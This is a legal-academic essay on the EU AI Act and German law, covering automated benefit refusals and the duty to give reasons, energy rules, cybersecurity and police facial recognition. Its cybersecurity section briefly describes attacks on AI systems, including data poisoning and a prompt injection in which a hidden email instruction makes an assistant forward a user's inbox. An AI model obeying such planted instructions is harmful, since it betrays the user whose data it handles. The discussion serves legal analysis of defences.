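Suppose a woman applies for basic income support in the spring of 2028, after the postponed high-risk duties have begun to apply. She has shared a flat with a man for eight months. If they are a couple who take responsibility for each other, his salary counts towards her needs. The law presumes that they are such a couple after a year of living together, or earlier if, for example, they have a child together or can draw on each other's money. The job centre's software analyses her rental contract and bank statements and estimates an 85 per cent probability that they are such a couple. The caseworker accepts the result and refuses the benefit because the man earns enough for both of them.

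The procedural part of the Social Code applies here instead of the Administrative Procedure Act, and it allows more automation. An authority may decide entirely by machine, even when it has discretion, unless there is reason for an official to deal with the case. But it must consider relevant facts from the applicant that the automatic procedure would miss. In this example a caseworker has decided, so the question is what the letter of refusal must contain.

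German law already requires the job centre to state the essential factual and legal grounds. It has to name the rule on couples, show how it calculated the income, and give the facts from which it infers that the two take responsibility for each other. A joint savings account would be such a fact, but "85 per cent" is not. The job centre must also investigate the facts itself, including those in the woman's favour. She can see the parts of her file that she needs to defend her interests. She can also object within a month and then go to the social court, which makes its own inquiries and isn't bound by the software's result.

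However, this duty does not expressly require the letter to mention the software. If the caseworker looks into the case because of the score, finds the joint account and cites it, the reasons may be complete without mentioning AI. That would be consistent with Wischmeyer's distinction between causes and reasons.

The AI Act closes this gap. Software that assesses entitlement to public benefits is high-risk, and under Article 26 the job centre must tell the woman that it is using such a system on her. Under Article 13, the provider's instructions must cover, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups. The caseworker should therefore be able to find out if it often mistakes flatmates for couples, but Article 13 gives the woman no right to see the instructions.

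Article 14 lets the caseworker reject the result, but automation bias may keep her from doing so. An expert statement submitted to the parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia attributes this risk to anchoring, in which people adjust too little from a suggested answer and more readily remember what agrees with it. The German duty to give reasons helps because a caseworker who has to name a joint account must first look for one.

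Under Article 86 the woman can ask what role the software played in the procedure and what the main elements of the decision were. The main elements overlap with the reasons she should already have, but the software's role is new to her, and she can use it in her objection. If she learns that the score rested mainly on the shared address, she can reply that flatmates also share an address. Her German right to reasons doesn't displace Article 86, because only an equivalent right in EU law can do that. The GDPR may contain such a right if the caseworker merely signed off the score. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the bank receiving it relies heavily on it, but it is less clear how this applies when the software and the caseworker belong to the same authority.

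Article 86 sets no deadline for the explanation, so the month for filing an objection may run out before she receives it. She would be wise to object at once and add her arguments later. The article also doesn't make a refusal invalid if the explanation is missing or poor. German law is not much stricter, as an authority can supply missing reasons while the case is in court. Neither set of rules clearly entitles her to a reconstruction of the calculation that produced her 85 per cent.

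Schleswig-Holstein's law on the use of data-driven technology in administration provides a stronger remedy, summarised in *KI in der Verwaltung* (2025), a presentation from NEGZ, a German network for digital government. A person can make a free "AI complaint" against a decision with a higher degree of automation, and a human must review it within a month. If the complaint succeeds, the decision is treated as if the person had never been notified of it, and only a human may issue a new one. The procedural part of the Social Code has nothing comparable. Hesse's HKIVerwG, which the presentation discusses alongside the Schleswig-Holstein law, ties the use of high-risk or profiling systems to a duty to give reasons.

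Galetta and Hofmann similarly argue in *Künstliche Intelligenz kommt, das öffentliche Recht bleibt* (2024) that the basic principles of public law also bind authorities that decide with AI, and they pay particular attention to the duty to give reasons. According to Ostfalia's *Prof. Dr. Huck veröffentlicht Beitrag zu Künstlicher Intelligenz im Verwaltungsrecht* (2026), an article by the law professor Winfried Huck deals with a tension between the AI Act and the Administrative Procedure Act. Huck also discusses documentation in light of Article 19(4) of the German constitution, which guarantees access to the courts against the state. The outcome in the example could depend on documentation. If the job centre updates its software and keeps no record of the version, the inputs and the score, it may be unable to tell the woman accurately what role the software played, and the court would be unable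 to check any explanation it gave.

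## After adoption (2024 to 2026): environmental harm, cybersecurity and facial recognition under the AI Act

The AI Act sorts AI systems by what people use them for. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but a service that generates millions of holiday pictures a day is not, however much electricity it needs. Environmental harm is therefore a difficult case for the risk-based approach. Wischmeyer discusses it in a 40-page chapter, "Ökologische Nachhaltigkeit durch KI-Regulierung" ("Ecological sustainability through AI regulation"), in *Das Recht der digital-ökologischen Transformation*, a volume on digital and ecological change that von Landenberg-Roberg and Pilniok (2025) edited. Their preface contrasts the hope that digital technology will speed up environmental reform with the growing amounts of energy and raw materials that the technology consumes.

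The volume's index lists the subjects of Wischmeyer's chapter but not his conclusions. He distinguishes "green in AI", which usually means making AI itself less wasteful, from "green by AI", which usually means using AI to reduce environmental damage elsewhere. He covers the training of models, their greenhouse gas emissions and the chip industry, and then what AI could do for the environment. The index also lists "techno-solutionist utopias" and, on AI's environmental uses, green marketing and rebound effects, in which savings lead to more consumption. If better route planning makes deliveries cheaper, for example, people may order more parcels.

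The second half of the chapter covers the AI Act's regulatory model, legislative history and constitutional aspects, and then energy information and voluntary codes. The last pages cover the German Energy Efficiency Act and the EU's Taxonomy Regulation, which defines what counts as a green investment.

### The Act's environmental provisions

Article 1 names environmental protection among the Act's aims, but the rules on which systems are high-risk do not mention it. To add a use to Annex III, the Commission must find a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has an article on the environment, and a recital of the Act refers to it. However, that article obliges the EU to build environmental protection into its policies, without giving individuals a right that a data centre's electricity consumption could infringe.

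The European Parliament's 2023 version went further and would have required developers to measure and log the consumption of energy and other resources, and to analyse and reduce foreseeable environmental risks. The Öko-Institut, a German environmental research institute, called this an important step but pointed out that Parliament, too, had not used ecological criteria to decide which systems to regulate. Lawmakers dropped most of these duties in the final negotiations.

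The Act covers some sudden damage. If a high-risk system that controls a gas network causes a large leak, the provider must report it, because the definition of a "serious incident" includes serious harm to the environment. Three provisions address the slow damage from electricity use.

The only binding environmental provision concerns general-purpose AI models. Under Article 53 and Annex XI, their providers must document a model's known or estimated energy consumption. A provider that does not know the figure may estimate it from the computing power used. For example, a company might train a model with 10^25 operations, on chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice and draw 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. The training would take about 7 million chip-hours and use about 10 gigawatt-hours of electricity, roughly what 3,000 German households use in a year. The energy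 figure does not account for water use, chip manufacture or whether the electricity came from coal or wind.

It is also unclear whether "energy consumption of the model" includes the energy used to run the model after training, which can exceed the energy used in training if millions of people use the model every day. In its code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, the Commission asks signatories for the energy used in training and for a benchmark of the computation needed to run the model.

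Providers give the documentation to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request, but the public does not see it. The separate information that providers must give to companies building on their models need not include energy figures. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model belongs to the most capable group. Wischmeyer argued in 2020 that supervisors should be told more than the public. His argument makes sense for trade secrets and source code, but it is a weaker reason for withholding energy figures, which anyone can understand and a city council or university might want to compare before choosing a model.

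Article 40, on technical standards, requires the Commission to ask the European standards bodies for documents on how to reduce the energy and other resources that high-risk systems consume, and on the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models. In EU product law, a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirement behind it. This presumption is the main reason for companies to follow such standards, but it does not help here because the Act has no requirement to save energy, so a company can ignore an efficiency standard without breaking any rule. By August 2028 the Commission must report on the progress of the standards for general-purpose models and consider whether binding measures are necessary.

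Article 95 encourages voluntary codes of conduct, which can include commitments to assess and reduce the environmental impact of AI systems. *KI-Regulierung im Zeichen der Nachhaltigkeit*, an article in a German journal on sustainable business, notes that the Act also encourages providers to use the efficiency standards voluntarily. Companies already have a financial reason to save electricity, but using less for each answer also lowers its cost and lets them sell more answers. A code that covers only efficiency therefore does not limit total electricity use.

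The Act also has provisions on "green by AI". Article 59 allows companies in a regulatory sandbox, where they test systems under an authority's supervision, to reuse personal data collected for another purpose. They may do this to develop AI for certain public interests, including biodiversity, pollution control and climate protection. Wischmeyer's chapter discusses sandboxes in two places.

### Whether a risk-based law can deal with energy use

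*KI-Regulierung im Zeichen der Nachhaltigkeit* concludes that ecological sustainability has not been central to AI regulation so far. It does say that the risk classes contribute to social sustainability, because they block some harmful uses. Environmental harm is harder to fit into these classes. When a hiring program discriminates, it harms identifiable people, and lawmakers can consider who might be affected and how badly. The emissions from one query are trivial and do not depend on who sends it or why. They cause harm only when added up across all queries, so a classification by use cannot account for that harm.

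A law could also grade AI by its energy consumption. The Act comes close to this for general-purpose models, since its strictest duties depend on the amount of computation used in training, and Annex XIII lists the estimated energy consumption of training as one way to express that amount. But the Act treats high consumption as a sign that a model is capable, and so possibly dangerous. The extra duties concern safety and security, and none requires the provider to use less electricity.

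Lawmakers could also regulate energy use through energy law instead of the AI Act. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act, as passed in 2023, covers data centres with a connection of at least 300 kilowatts, whatever they compute. Those that start operating from July 2026 may use at most 0.2 kilowatt-hours on cooling and other overheads for every kilowatt-hour that reaches the computers. This limit is easy to measure and needs no definition of AI. But it restricts only the overhead, so an efficient data centre may grow without restriction, and it does not apply to a model trained in Texas. The AI Act applies to such a model once the provider offers it in the EU, which is the best argument for putting at least some energy rules in the Act.

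Philipp Hacker, a law professor in Frankfurt an der Oder, has proposed much stricter rules. Universität Hamburg (2024), announcing a talk by him, summarised his criticism that AI regulation in the EU and elsewhere concentrates on trustworthiness and accountability and overlooks the environment. In "Sustainable AI Regulation", published the same year in the *Common Market Law Review*, he supports disclosure of emissions but thinks it will not be enough on its own. He also proposes duties to design for sustainability, restrictions on training data and caps on consumption, and considers including AI in the EU's emissions trading system. He suggests limiting some data protection rights where they conflict seriously with sustainability. For example, if a company had to retrain a large model to erase one person's data, the energy required might count against the request.

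A cap would limit the total however many queries people send. But European power stations already need emission allowances, so a second cap on AI might only free allowances for someone else to use. It would also need a rule for deciding whose computing matters most, which emissions trading leaves to the price. The data protection suggestion would let a company cite the size of its own model as a reason to refuse a person's request.

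Wischmeyer and Hacker both look beyond the AI Act to other laws and explain in detail how AI causes emissions. According to the index, only other contributors' chapters of the volume mention emissions trading. The last third of Wischmeyer's chapter is closer to innovation policy, with index entries on innovation research, sandboxes and green investment. These instruments are better suited to changing what companies develop than Hacker's caps, which limit the use of AI directly.

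### Cybersecurity

Hacker is also an editor of *The Oxford Handbook of the Foundations and Regulation of Generative AI*, in which Wischmeyer published "Generative AI and Cybersecurity" (online since 2025). In the same handbook, Hacker, Engel and colleagues (2026) name cybersecurity among the main concerns about generative AI, along with misinformation, discrimination and its lack of sustainability.

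Attackers can target an AI system or use one as a tool. Article 15 of the AI Act deals with attacks on high-risk systems. Providers must protect them against, among other things:

- data poisoning, in which someone plants false examples in the training data;
- model poisoning, in which someone tampers with a ready-made component that the provider builds in;
- adversarial examples, which are inputs made to cause a mistake, such as a sticker that makes a camera misread a road sign;
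- attacks on confidentiality, for instance to extract personal data from the model.

Generative AI has introduced a new kind of attack called prompt injection. An assistant that sorts its user's email may read a message containing hidden instructions to forward the whole inbox, and may follow them because it can't reliably distinguish instructions from content. Article 15 is broad enough to cover such attacks, since it requires protection in general against outsiders who try to change a system's behaviour. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and an email assistant is not normally one.

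Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to secure the model and its physical infrastructure. Someone who steals a copy of a model can remove its safeguards. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which under the 2025 code of practice include the use of models for cyberattacks. The AI Act adds little to the criminal law that applies to people who use a model to write convincing phishing emails.

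Other EU laws cover much of the rest of cybersecurity. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices, including security updates, and will apply in full from 11 December 2027. It treats a high-risk AI system that meets these requirements as also meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. The NIS 2 Directive applies to operators of important services, such as energy suppliers and hospitals. Germany transposed it in December 2025, mainly by rewriting the law on its cybersecurity agency, the BSI. Wischmeyer is writing a commentary on that law.

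If attackers exploit a flaw in AI software to switch off the pumps at a large waterworks, the utility must send the BSI an early warning within 24 hours under the German law. Since September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has also required the software company to report, within 24 hours, any flaw that attackers are actively exploiting. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, the company may also have to report a serious incident, unless an equivalent duty already covers it.

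The overlap has a benefit, however. An email assistant not covered by Article 15 can still fall under the Cyber Resilience Act as software, and a hospital that uses it must consider the risk under the NIS 2 rules. The gap left by the AI Act's risk classes is therefore smaller for cybersecurity than for the environment.

### Facial recognition in Germany

Wischmeyer and Mauer's seven-page study of Germany appeared in the *European Review of Digital Administration & Law*. It belongs to a series of country reports that also covers France, Greece, Italy and Slovakia. The comparison is useful because the AI Act leaves each member state to decide whether its police may use live facial recognition.

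The Act regulates searches after the event less strictly, for example when an officer compares a picture from a bank's camera with a police database. The systems used for this are high-risk but not prohibited. Under Article 26, police need authorisation from a court or an administrative authority, within 48 hours at the latest, and each search must relate to a specific offence. They don't need authorisation for the initial identification of a possible suspect based on objective facts connected with the offence, which covers a large share of ordinary searches.

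Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office has run a system for such searches since 2008. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI Justice Atlas Germany* reports that the system held more than 7 million images in June 2026 and considers its statutory basis unclear. The authorities rely on general powers to compare data. *Automatisierte Gesichtserkennung in der Strafverfolgung*, a book on facial recognition in criminal investigations, argues that there is no legal basis and proposes a new law.

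The courts have not settled the question. After the riots at the 2017 G20 summit in Hamburg, the police built a database of faces from video footage. The city's data protection commissioner ordered them to delete it because he saw no legal basis for it, but an administrative court overturned the order in 2019.

Live recognition raises a further constitutional problem. In December 2018 the Federal Constitutional Court held that automatic number plate checks interfere with the rights of every driver they record, even those the computer immediately clears. The same reasoning should apply to faces, which people can't leave behind as they can a car. In its 2023 judgment on police data analysis, the court added that the legislature itself must set the main limits. Germany's data protection authorities similarly called for specific and proportionate legal bases wherever the AI Act and the constitution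 allow the technology, in a resolution reported in heise online's *Automated facial recognition*.

Lawmakers have begun to provide them. Hesse changed its police law in December 2024, and police in Frankfurt started using live recognition around the main station in July 2025. In July 2026 the Bundestag voted for a new Federal Police Act. According to Biometric Update's *German lawmakers approve live facial recognition use by federal police*, it would allow live recognition where there is urgent danger to the state or an individual, and would also cover automated threat detection on video. The bill still had to go to the Bundesrat after the summer.

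A separate plan would let investigators search for a suspect's face in publicly accessible images online. Biometric Update's *Germany moves to allow police facial recognition searches of online images* reports that eco, an internet industry association, called the draft a "blueprint for digital mass surveillance". The draft may also conflict with the AI Act's ban on building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping. An expert study for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, covered in heise online's *Study*, argues that nobody can search the internet for a face without first collecting and indexing the images in a database. If that is right, the police would need a database that the Act prohibits, and a German law could not authorise it. The government could try to avoid "untargeted" scraping by limiting the collection to selected websites, but such a narrow search would often miss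 the suspect.

### Delays and supervision

The ban on scraping already applies. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending regulation of July 2026, postponed a set of high-risk duties to December 2027, including the rules on searches after the event and Article 15 on cybersecurity. When the Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late. It wanted the duties to begin once the standards and other aids were available, or by fixed dates at the latest. The final text made those latest dates the starting dates.

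The delay does not affect the duty to document the energy use of general-purpose models. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

Germany should have designated supervisors by August 2025, but the government did not send its implementing bill to the Bundesrat until six months later. The bill makes the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecommunications and energy networks, the main supervisor. Existing authorities supervise AI in the sectors they already oversee, so the financial regulator BaFin covers banking and product safety authorities cover products such as machinery.

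For police, migration and the courts, the AI Act requires a supervisor as independent as a data protection authority. The bill creates an independent chamber inside the Federal Network Agency for this purpose. The data protection authorities had wanted the task. They already supervise how the police handle personal data and will continue to do so, so two bodies may examine the same facial recognition system under different laws. But a single agency can afford engineers whom sixteen state data protection offices would struggle to recruit, and Wischmeyer had in 2020 called for supervisory authorities to have technical expertise.

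The publication list Wischmeyer updated in October 2025 has no title on German supervision of the Act. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus a month later.
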